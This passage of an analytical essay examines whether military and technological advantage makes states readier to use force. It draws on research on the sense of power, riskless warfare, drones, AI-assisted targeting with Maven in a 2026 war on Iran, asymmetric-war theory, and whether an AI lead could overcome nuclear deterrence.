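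A supporter of Vladimir Putin might believe both that he had made Russia strong and that the West was hostile just because they had heard both on Russian state television. Pomeroy controls for membership of the ruling party, but many people support a president without joining his party. Gries (2022) proposes more generally in *Beyond Power Politics* that ideology shapes how people see foreign threats and national power. If so, the two beliefs could be correlated even if neither caused the other.

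To study the Cold War, Pomeroy trained a computer model on more than 142 million words of American foreign-policy documents. The model places words close together if they tend to appear near similar words. Words for a Soviet threat were closer to words for American strength than to words for American weakness. The difference was 0.081 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.079 for China and 0.061 for the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam.

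The result may partly reflect how officials write about threats, because the words for strength include "power" and "capable", which officials also use about an enemy's forces. Pomeroy combines these words with "us", "we" and "our" to tie them to the United States, but an official who writes "we are worried about Soviet capabilities" uses both kinds of word without feeling strong.

Psychological theory also leaves open whether power raises or lowers threat perception. *The Psychology of Power*, an earlier working paper by Pomeroy (2021), followed the leading theory at the time and listed attention to threats as an effect of lacking power, but it also raised the possibility that power increases threat perception. In earlier experiments that varied military strength, David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero found that people on the stronger side saw less military threat.

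Pomeroy also suggests that rising states may feel more threatened than declining ones, but the American calls for preventive war around 1950 fit Fearon's account of declining states better.

Waltz and Pomeroy disagree less than they seem to. In a later essay, *With Great Power Comes Great Insecurity* (2025), Pomeroy accepts that power can make a state materially safer, but argues that its leaders may not feel safer. He fears that the United States and China will each build up their forces for reassurance, become more suspicious as a result, and build up further. He advises officials in both countries to reason as if they ran weak governments.

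### From feeling strong to supporting force

A leader can favour war without being afraid. In *Hawks Become Us*, Pomeroy reports on five surveys in the United States, China and Russia and an experiment on Americans. People who felt their country was stronger than others were more likely to hold hawkish views, meaning they trusted force and threats of force to achieve their country's aims. This sense of power explained hawkish views better than personality or moral outlook did. It also predicted opinions on specific questions, such as whether to use nuclear weapons against Iran.

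A published reply, *Evolution, Sex and Narcissism* (2024), suggests evolution, gender and emotion as other possible influences. Pomeroy's answer, *The Sense of Power and Foreign Policy Hawkishness* (2024), also discusses persuasion by elites. This is important to the argument about leading states because if politicians tell the public that the country is strong and ought to fight, the two beliefs will be correlated in surveys even if feeling strong has no effect on the politicians.

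Yin (2017) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. As a country pulls ahead of its rivals, its citizens become more confident of winning a war and therefore more willing to start one. This can happen even when they judge their chances correctly.

It is hard to know how well any of these people represent leaders. Pomeroy's experiments used convenience samples of people who had signed up to take online surveys, and the war was imaginary, so none of them faced its consequences. A president has advisers and secret intelligence, and has to face the families of dead soldiers. The Russian survey comes closest to testing real decision-makers, but it included journalists, academics and business people as well as officials.

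People who seek power may also be more hawkish than the public. The Libertarian Institute's *What Do Think Tanks Think?* reports that foreign-policy experts at think tanks scored almost half a standard deviation higher than professors on a measure of hawkishness. It suggests that hawks care more about influencing policy and so seek positions close to power. If so, public surveys may understate how ready officials are to fight. But hawks presumably want influence in weak states too, so this explanation cannot show that a military lead makes leaders more hawkish.

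The evidence that confidence makes people readier to use force is stronger than the evidence that fear does. In the larger American experiment, telling participants that a strike would probably work changed their support for attacking far more than it changed their view of the neighbour's intentions.

### Kahn's paradox of riskless warfare

A government that expects to lose few soldiers has less to fear from its own voters. In *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, Kaempf traces the American effort to reduce casualties to the Vietnam War, in which about 58,000 Americans died. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and invested heavily in precision weapons. By the 1991 Gulf War, keeping American losses low was an aim of military operations, because leaders feared heavy losses would turn the public and Congress against the war. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia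 for 78 days over its treatment of Kosovo and lost nobody to enemy fire.

Prospect's *Virtual war* (2000) described the citizens of NATO countries as spectators of the 1999 Kosovo campaign, and asked what democratic restraints would remain if wars no longer required mobilisation or sacrifice.

The legal scholar Paul Kahn also saw a moral problem, which he described in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong personally, many of them conscripts who had no say in the war. Kahn thinks this is justified because each side puts the other in danger, so each acts in self-defence. He wrote in Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015) that "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill". Every army tries to protect its own soldiers, but if one succeeded completely, its soldiers could no longer claim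 self-defence. Kahn concludes that force without risk must become a kind of policing, with different rules on when to shoot and different institutions to control the decision. Under policing rules, an officer may shoot a gunman who is about to kill someone but may not bomb a barracks full of sleeping conscripts.

The comparison with policing also raises a difficulty for Kahn. A police marksman who is in no danger may still shoot a gunman to save a hostage, so self-defence is not the only justification for killing. A drone pilot might likewise be protecting villagers or soldiers on the ground. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that commanders with a just cause have a duty to use drones where they can, because it is wrong to expose soldiers to unnecessary risk. Simpson (2015), in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, applies Kahn's reasoning only to cases in which the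 weaker side poses no threat to the superpower at all. That makes the argument more persuasive, but it covers fewer wars.

The British won at Chuenpi in 1841 without losing a man. Kaempf calls the present imbalance of risk unprecedented, but that may be true only of its scale.

Kahn's paradox concerns the morality of killing and does not show that states with a technological lead fight more often. For low risk to cause more wars, leaders must be more willing to fight when they expect few of their own troops to die. American forces overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq with few losses, but by August 2012, according to Kaempf, 1,961 Americans had died in the Afghan war and 4,422 in the Iraq war. A technological lead can therefore tempt leaders into a war that turns out to kill many of their own troops.

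### Shaw on who bears the risk

The sociologist Martin Shaw (2004), in *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq*, argues that Western armies have moved much of the risk of war onto other people. Their aircraft fly too high for most enemies to reach, and local allies do much of the fighting on the ground. Commanders know that some bombs will hit civilians by mistake, and governments try to limit the news coverage. Shaw thinks this makes war less politically risky for governments, because the main danger to them since Vietnam has been television footage of people dying.

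His estimates show how unevenly the deaths fell:

| War | Western troops killed by the enemy | Civilians killed directly by Western forces | Civilian deaths caused indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf, 1991 | 250 | 3,500 | 60,000–111,000 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | 500 | Perhaps a few |
| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | 1,000–10,000 | 3,200 (to January 2002) |
| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | 3,750–9,900 | Thousands |

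The figures for indirect deaths are especially rough. For Afghanistan, the researcher Carl Conetta estimated that between 8,000 and 18,000 people had died of hunger, cold, disease or injuries suffered while fleeing. He attributed at least 40 percent of those deaths to the war and the crisis it caused. Forty percent of the lower estimate is 3,200 deaths, but a different percentage would have been about as easy to defend.

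Shaw's moral objection draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who holds that soldiers must accept some risk to save civilians. By Shaw's count, the enemy killed one American in the first three months of the Afghan campaign, while American bombs killed at least 1,000 civilians. He concludes that the armed forces took far less risk than Walzer could fairly ask of them.

Shaw accepts that these wars killed far fewer civilians directly than the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and that the bombing probably killed more soldiers than civilians. Putting troops at more risk would not always have helped civilians, because frightened soldiers call in artillery and shoot at cars that fail to stop at checkpoints. A drone operator can watch a house for hours and hold fire when a child appears, but whether that happens depends on the orders and on how much time commanders allow.

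### Drones and the public

Drones offer a good test of the political mechanism because they remove the pilot from danger. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke report from a series of survey experiments on Americans that drones can raise support for using force, chiefly in comparison with ground troops, but that the effect varies with the circumstances. This is roughly what we should expect, since bomber crews are already fairly safe over a country with weak air defences. Air power may have brought most of the fall in political risk before drones arrived.

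Support for drones is also fragile. Sarah Kreps found in 2014 that it fell when survey questions mentioned civilian deaths or doubts about the strikes' legality. The legal scholar Anders Henriksen thinks the lack of risk that attracts governments to drones is also one of the main reasons many people feel uncomfortable with them. So a government can lose some support at home even in a war where its own side has no casualties. However, these studies measure approval, and a president may order a strike that the public never hears about.

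Drones may also make it easier to stop a crisis from growing. Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which teams of security professionals had to respond after an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. Teams that had lost a drone escalated less than teams that had lost a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg accepts that states with drones may launch more missions, but he argues that losing a drone puts less pressure on leaders to retaliate.

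A real case seems to support him. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it, saying it would have killed about 150 people. He also said it would have made a big difference if an American had been on board. But in 1969 North Korea shot down a crewed American surveillance aircraft, killing all 31 people on board, and President Nixon did not strike back. The wargames are more convincing than either case because they changed only the type of aircraft.

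### Frequency, destruction and accountability

When people argue about whether advanced weapons make war worse, some mean that leaders will use force more often, others that each use will do more damage, and others that nobody will be held accountable afterwards. One of these can increase while another decreases. Suppose precision weapons cut the civilian deaths in a typical operation from 100 to 20. If the government then launches six operations where it would have launched one, total civilian deaths rise from 100 to 120.

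The evidence on drones and public opinion is mostly about how often states use force. It suggests that a leading state will do so somewhat more readily when its own people are safe. Lin-Greenberg's wargames do not contradict this, because they are about what happens once a crisis has begun.

How much damage each use of force does depends heavily on the government's aim. Precise weapons let a government destroy one building and spare the street, but they can also help it destroy many buildings quickly. Quincy Institute's *The Two Biggest Global Trends Are at War* cites Russia's war in Ukraine and Israel's in Gaza to show how much damage a state can now do from the air. The essay also argues that national identity makes conquered people hard to rule. A leading state may therefore be able to destroy a country much more easily than control it, and may keep bombing because it has no other way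 to get what it wants.

Accountability can weaken even when a campaign is short and fairly precise. In 2011 the United States joined the bombing of Libya. American law requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. President Obama continued without approval, and his lawyers argued that the operation did not count as hostilities, partly because the United States had no troops on the ground and faced little risk of casualties.

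Kahn's proposal to treat riskless force as policing might not fix this. *Lethal Force at Home and Abroad* finds that an American president faces more legal constraints than a police officer when deciding whether to kill someone.

Accountability also depends on whether the victims can reach a court. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American aircraft killed nine British soldiers by mistake. Their families sued the British defence ministry and tried to have the American airmen called as witnesses. The families did not get everything they wanted, but they made the deaths a public issue. After the Kosovo war, a committee advising the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined NATO's bombing, including a strike on a television station that killed 16 people. The committee recommended against an investigation.

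## The 2026 war on Iran and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, hitting more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit a girls' school. American officers could work this fast partly because an AI targeting system combined intelligence data and proposed targets for people to approve. By the end of the first month the number of targets had reached 13,000, according to the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

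Monteiro expects a state without a military equal to fight opponents like Iran, which had a nuclear programme but no nuclear weapons, and no great power that would go to war for it. In December 2026 the war is still going on, and Iran is still attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. This counts against the idea that a technological lead lets a state impose its will by force, since such a lead should have worked against an opponent like Iran.

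### From data to an approved target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than people could watch. AI models marked vehicles and people in the footage so analysts knew where to look. The project later grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the data company Palantir. All the main branches of the American armed forces now use Maven, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project.

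Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and puts it on one screen. AI models search the images for objects of military interest, such as missile launchers, and the software combines what they find with other information about the same place. It then proposes targets, and people review them and decide whether to strike. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said that Maven identified the most important targets in Iran and helped to choose the weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes.

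Human approval can become a formality. One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He was free to refuse any of them, but when most proposals look right and another is always waiting, an officer has little time or reason to look for the wrong one.

The pace in Iran was much faster than in earlier operations. In February 2024 American forces used Maven to help identify more than 85 targets for one night of strikes in Iraq and Syria, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. An American corps that used Maven to find Russian targets for Ukraine identified at most 267 in a day.

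A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but officers could have had longer to check each one because many people were working at once. Fifty teams dividing the targets equally, for example, would have had 72 minutes for each. Planners had also probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. Still, Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), said that the faster tempo pushed commanders to create targets more quickly.

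### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare puts the toll at more than 170. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

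American officials have told several news organisations that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school. The same reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress called for the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late November.

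The most detailed claim about the inquiry comes from PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), which says that officials involved in the investigation admitted the military had known within hours that it was responsible. PressTV belongs to the Iranian state, a party to the war, so the claim needs independent confirmation, although it is consistent with what American officials have told other reporters.

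It is therefore unclear how much Maven contributed. If an old record lists a building as a barracks and nobody corrects it when a school moves in, software that relies on the record may propose the school as a target. An officer with a paper file could make the same mistake. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. To judge AI's role in Minab, we would need to know what data the system had, whether it or a person first proposed the building, and how carefully anyone checked.

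Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster. He worries more about whether anyone checks the result afterwards than about whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The long silence about Minab is a bad sign, because officers cannot learn much from an inquiry they have not seen.

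### Maven in Somalia

One school strike cannot show whether AI targeting kills more civilians overall. For that we need many strikes, with and without AI. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a study by Airwars and The Intercept, looked at Somalia, where the United States was fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Maven arrived at an American base there in December 2017, and the study compared the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results:

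| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, the second period's 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the first period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher average toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but this could easily be due to chance, because only roughly nine strikes harmed civilians in the first period and just over thirty in the second.

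At about the same time, in March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2020). This removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. His administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules could have produced more strikes and more deaths even without Maven.

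The looser rules were in force for about the last nine months of the "before" period, so the study does not cleanly compare strict rules with loose ones either. A better test would compare those nine months with the next two years, since the rules were similar but only the later period had Maven. That test would still have few strikes to compare, and other changes in the war could explain a difference.

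Maven also seems to have had little influence at first. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, so it cannot have contributed to any deaths during that time. They later found it sometimes helped, though more than half of its detections were wrong. Because the study covers an early, unreliable system, its results may not apply to the one officers used in Iran.

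The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a running tally, estimates that American actions there have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The study's minimum for just four of those years is 104, which is above the low end of that range. The tally includes only deaths that the military has confirmed or that were reported by sources Airwars considers fair, so the study's count probably includes deaths based on weaker reports. This may not distort the comparison much if the study used the same standard for both periods.

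The American military has confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia over the whole campaign, but the true number is probably higher. It first said that a strike in April 2018 had killed no civilians, then admitted a year later that the strike had killed two.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is fair, but the looser rules could have caused the rise in deaths and could also have hidden any benefit from Maven. We cannot tell from the study whether the same strikes, under the same rules, would have killed fewer civilians without Maven.

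### The military's case for AI targeting

Supporters argue that AI helps commanders make better decisions as well as faster ones. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and decide before the enemy can react. Speed can save lives on a military's own side, for example by letting it destroy a missile launcher before it can fire again.

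AI could also prevent mistakes. In 2021 an American drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. Google had let its Maven contract end after employees protested, and one member of the Maven team later argued that the civilians would have lived if Google had not held the project back. Another said that an algorithm would never have taken a shot he saw in 2011, when American forces fired on their own side. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* suggests using software to monitor the area around a target and send an alert if more people appear.

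This is plausible, since AI models can monitor many video feeds at once and do not get tired. During one American raid, Maven detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human observer had missed. But Lewis says that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so developers rarely build them. Software designed to find as many targets as possible will not necessarily warn its users about children.

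Detecting a vehicle is also much easier than knowing who is inside it. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had overlooked, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim. If Barakat is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the attack killed two civilians.

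The Pentagon has nevertheless committed itself to the technology. In March 2026 it made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. Its latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for command systems that use AI. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI speeds up operations but argues that analysts must know when to question its recommendations. Questioning them takes time, which a commander who wants hundreds of targets a day may be reluctant to give analysts.

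### What 13,000 targets achieved

Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that by July his forces had "mostly exhausted" their list of targets, according to Axios's sources. American generals and officials had run into the same problem in Korea and Afghanistan. A short list can mean that a campaign has destroyed most of its intended targets, but the enemy may still be able to fight, because the list contains only the targets that planners have found and chosen.

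The United States began a naval blockade of Iran on 13 April. In June the two sides signed a memorandum meant to end the war, and the United States paused the blockade. The truce soon broke down. On 7 July, ABC13 Houston's *CENTCOM launches 'powerful' airstrikes in response to Iranian attacks* (2026) reported that the United States had bombed Iran hours after attacks on three merchant ships. Each side accused the other of breaking the agreement. A few days later Trump declared the ceasefire over but said talks would continue, according to Holland and Alashray's *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (2026). The blockade resumed on 13 July.

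Iran's attacks on shipping then increased. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026) cites a British centre that collects reports from merchant ships. The centre recorded 53 attacks in and around the strait from March to September, about eight a month, and 31 in October. The International Maritime Organization, which counts more cautiously, also found a marked rise.

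There are two blockades. Iran threatens ships that cross the strait without its permission, and the United States turns back ships linked to Iran. The strait is closed to normal traffic, but some oil still gets out because small tankers cross with their tracking systems switched off and pass their cargo to larger ones on the other side. On 3 December Iran claimed that another tanker had struck one of its mines, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), a repost of CBS News coverage.

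Iran has suffered too. American officials said in November that the blockade had stopped it from exporting more than $30 billion worth of oil, and by early December the United States had turned back 163 ships. Trump called it "the best Blockade in Naval history" and claimed that the United States could end the war very quickly. But negotiations have stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), and Khamenei's son now leads the country. In June, *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) concluded that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals.

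Maven was not designed to help a president judge whether a war would achieve its purpose. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* likewise argues that the technology helped with operations rather than strategy. This could make war more likely, since a government that is very good at destroying targets may overestimate what destroying them will achieve.

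We do not know whether Maven made Trump more willing to attack. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without anything like it, and Iran's nuclear programme gave Washington a motive unrelated to AI. The war is stronger evidence that a technological lead speeds up destruction than that it makes leaders choose war.

### Why strong states lose wars

Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) argued that strong states often lose wars against weaker opponents because they have less at stake. In Vietnam, the United States had far more firepower, but because North Vietnam could not invade America, the American government had to justify every year of fighting to people whose survival was not at stake. The North Vietnamese leaders believed that they were fighting for their country's independence and would accept much higher losses. They could win without defeating the American army, by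 fighting until the war became too unpopular in the United States.

Unequal stakes cannot be the whole explanation. Britain's survival was never at risk in Sudan, yet Kitchener crushed the Mahdists at Omdurman in a morning. Ivan Arreguín-Toft, another political scientist, pointed out in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) that strong states have won most unequal wars but have done so less and less often:

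| Period | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1998 | 45.0% | 55.0% |

He thinks strategy explains who wins. Each side can fight directly, by trying to destroy the enemy's armed forces, or indirectly, by trying to wear down its will to fight. When both use the same approach, the stronger side can use its full advantage and usually wins quickly, as it did at Omdurman. When the weaker side avoids battle and fights as guerrillas, a conventional army has trouble finding anything decisive to attack. The war drags on, and the stronger side's public grows tired of it.

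In his data, stronger sides won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach but only 37 percent of those in which their approaches differed. The choice of strategy may not explain the whole gap. A movement with mountainous terrain, foreign weapons and popular support may choose guerrilla war because it already has a good chance of surviving one, and some of its success would then come from those advantages rather than from the strategy.

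Like other lists of wars, the data leave out countries that gave in without a fight. This omission might partly explain the decline since 1950. A weak state that expects to lose has less reason to fight, and one that expects to hold out may refuse demands it would once have accepted.

Arreguín-Toft finds that a strong state can counter an indirect strategy, such as guerrilla war, by attacking civilians, which he calls barbarism. Britain defeated Boer guerrillas in South Africa by burning farms and putting families in camps, where tens of thousands of people died. A state that cannot win without attacking civilians may therefore be tempted to wage a more destructive war. Arreguín-Toft warns that such methods make the peace much harder to keep, but a government that is losing may not look that far ahead.

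### Does Iran fit?

Mack's argument fits this war well in some ways. Iran's leaders are fighting for their survival, whereas no American government will fall to an Iranian army. The war has become less popular in the United States, and Trump and Vice President Vance have acknowledged that it probably contributed to Republican losses in the November elections. Sina Toossi, an analyst quoted by ABC News, thinks Iran is attacking tankers to create enough economic pressure to make Washington negotiate.

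In the Vietnam War, political pressure came mainly from the deaths of American soldiers. In the war on Iran, the deadliest attack on American troops, a drone strike in Kuwait, killed six, and most of the political pressure seems to have come from other sources, including higher oil prices. Better weapons can protect soldiers and so make a war easier to start, as the evidence on casualties suggested, but they cannot stop the war from raising fuel prices for voters.

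Iran's strategy also resembles the indirect approach. Mines, drones and attacks on merchant ships let it do damage without defeating the American fleet. But Arreguín-Toft's theory is mainly about armies fighting over territory, and the United States has relied on air strikes and a blockade instead of trying to occupy Iran, so guerrillas have no occupation to wear down. Iran is trying to outlast a blockade, which costs the United States much less than an occupation would and so may be easier to sustain.

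By Arreguín-Toft's own measure, the war does not count as asymmetric. He multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces, halves the result for the stronger side, and calls a war asymmetric if that half is at least five times the weaker side's result. The United States has about 340 million people and 1.3 million active troops, and Iran has about 90 million people and 600,000 troops, so half the American result is about four times the Iranian one.

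This measure leaves out technology, which let the United States hit 13,000 targets in a month, but it helps explain why those strikes did not make Iran obey. Iran is a large country whose government could replace its dead leader, and keeping a narrow strait dangerous takes far fewer weapons than defending a whole coast. A smaller country far from any vital shipping route might have given in to the same attack.

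Neither theory predicts who will yield first. Iran might still give up part of its nuclear programme to recover its oil income, which would give the United States some gain from the war. The wider settlement under discussion would give it less. The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026) reported that negotiators in September were exploring a deal in which Washington would lift its blockade and Tehran would reopen the strait, which had been open before the war.

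## Whether one state could gain a decisive advantage over nuclear rivals

The United States could bomb Iran with little risk to American cities, but Russia and China could answer an attack with nuclear missiles, even if the rest of their technology fell far behind. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what even very advanced states can impose on others. A lead in AI would give one state control over its nuclear rivals only if it allowed that state to overcome their nuclear deterrents.

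### A decisive advantage and an ordinary lead

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition of it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition from a forthcoming paper by Coates, under which a state must be able to secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. A state that disarmed its rivals and ruled the world for ten years would meet Bostrom's definition but not Coates's. Coates's definition better fits the premise of a lasting hierarchy because it requires the advantage to last.

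An ordinary technological lead falls far short of a decisive advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* contrasts two ways in which AI could strengthen a country. It could spread gradually through the economy, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, and give the first country to develop it no decisive military advantage. Or it could arrive more like nuclear weapons, as a single development that shifts the balance of power at once. Even then, the advantage over a nuclear rival would be decisive only if it took away that rival's ability to threaten retaliation.

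Whether a lead in AI is decisive also depends on its size. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country with level-30 AI might be able to dominate one with level-15 AI, yet have no decisive advantage over one with level-29 AI. If so, a country would gain very little by finishing just ahead of its rivals.

### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting a decisive advantage runs as follows:

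1. AI does more and more of the work of AI research, so the research speeds up.
2. The country that gets there first pulls further ahead.
3. Its AI designs new weapons, sensors and defences, and its factories build them in large numbers.
4. These defeat its rivals' second-strike forces.
5. The leader imposes its terms on everyone else.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that one state could gain a decisive advantage over nuclear rivals in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length. He thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. During an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, the leading state could have systems far above human ability while its rival's were still roughly at human level. He expects superhuman hacking and billions of drones. Better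 sensors would improve missile defence, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. The leading state could then destroy a rival's armed forces without heavy losses, even if the rival had nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China a deal instead of fighting that war, once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would stay out of Chinese affairs and share the benefits, in return for rules against the spread of superintelligence. In his version, the fifth step could happen without fighting.

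Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a similar argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors who overran the Aztecs, and they think AI surveillance could make that country's rule unshakable. However, they expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain such a monopoly before it succeeds. The Aztecs are also a poor comparison for a nuclear power. The conquistadors owed much of their victory to smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies, and the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear power, could not destroy their attacker's cities.

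Because each step depends on the ones before it, small doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the whole sequence. Someone who gave each of the five steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, should give the whole sequence about 33 percent. At 60 percent each, the figure is about 8 percent.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The first step has the best evidence, though that evidence was thin until recently. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed what Anthropic had written about AI-driven research in its February risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey was little help in judging the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before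 AI could do all of it by itself.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which it wrote with access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot check these estimates properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

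Later that month, METR reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete half the time, most of them in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In March 2025, AI could handle tasks of about an hour. Public models now handle tasks of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set.

Producing more code does not speed up research by the same amount. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to model the difference, though he stresses that some of his colleagues disagree. If a team spends half its time writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results, instant, free code can at most double its output. The speed-up can exceed that only if AI also takes over the deciding.

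The second step, in which a small lead grows, requires the leader's research to be fast and the rival's to stay slow. If the leader is three months ahead when its research doubles in speed, and the rival continues at the old pace, the leader will be fifteen months ahead a year later, measured in progress at the old pace. If the rival instead reaches the same point three months after the leader and speeds up in the same way, the lead grows to six months of old-pace progress and then stops growing.

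IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a reason to expect more than one doubling. Chip production and algorithms have room to improve by many orders of magnitude, so the feedback could continue for a long time. With each further doubling, a three-month lead would mean a larger gap in ability. METR's assessment covers one company and one doubling, so it supports the first step fairly well but the second only weakly, especially as the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best public American models.

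METR's findings also don't measure AI's ability to develop weapons. Its time-horizon tasks are mostly software problems, and a model can attempt each one thousands of times in an afternoon. An engineer who wants to detect submarines needs instruments in the water, recordings of real submarines and a factory to make the equipment. AI could help with all of these, but even if a model can do 27 hours' worth of programming, the work may still be delayed until a ship is available.

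### Disarming a nuclear rival

An attacker can know where missile silos are because they do not move, but submarines hide in the ocean, and mobile launchers are trucks or trains that can drive away. To escape nuclear retaliation, the attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of these submarines and launchers at about the same time, because the first explosions would warn the crews of the rest. It would also have to stop the rival's leaders from ordering a launch, and shoot down any missiles that were launched anyway.

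AI might help with the search by combining satellite images, radio signals and underwater sound faster than human analysts can. Some parts of the chain of command would be harder to break than others. AI-aided targeting does nothing against a command bunker 700 metres underground, Luisa Rodriguez notes in the summary of her 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani. The digital networks that connect such a bunker to the weapons are more exposed, so a cyberattack may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. But some states have systems designed to retaliate even if an attack disables their command networks.

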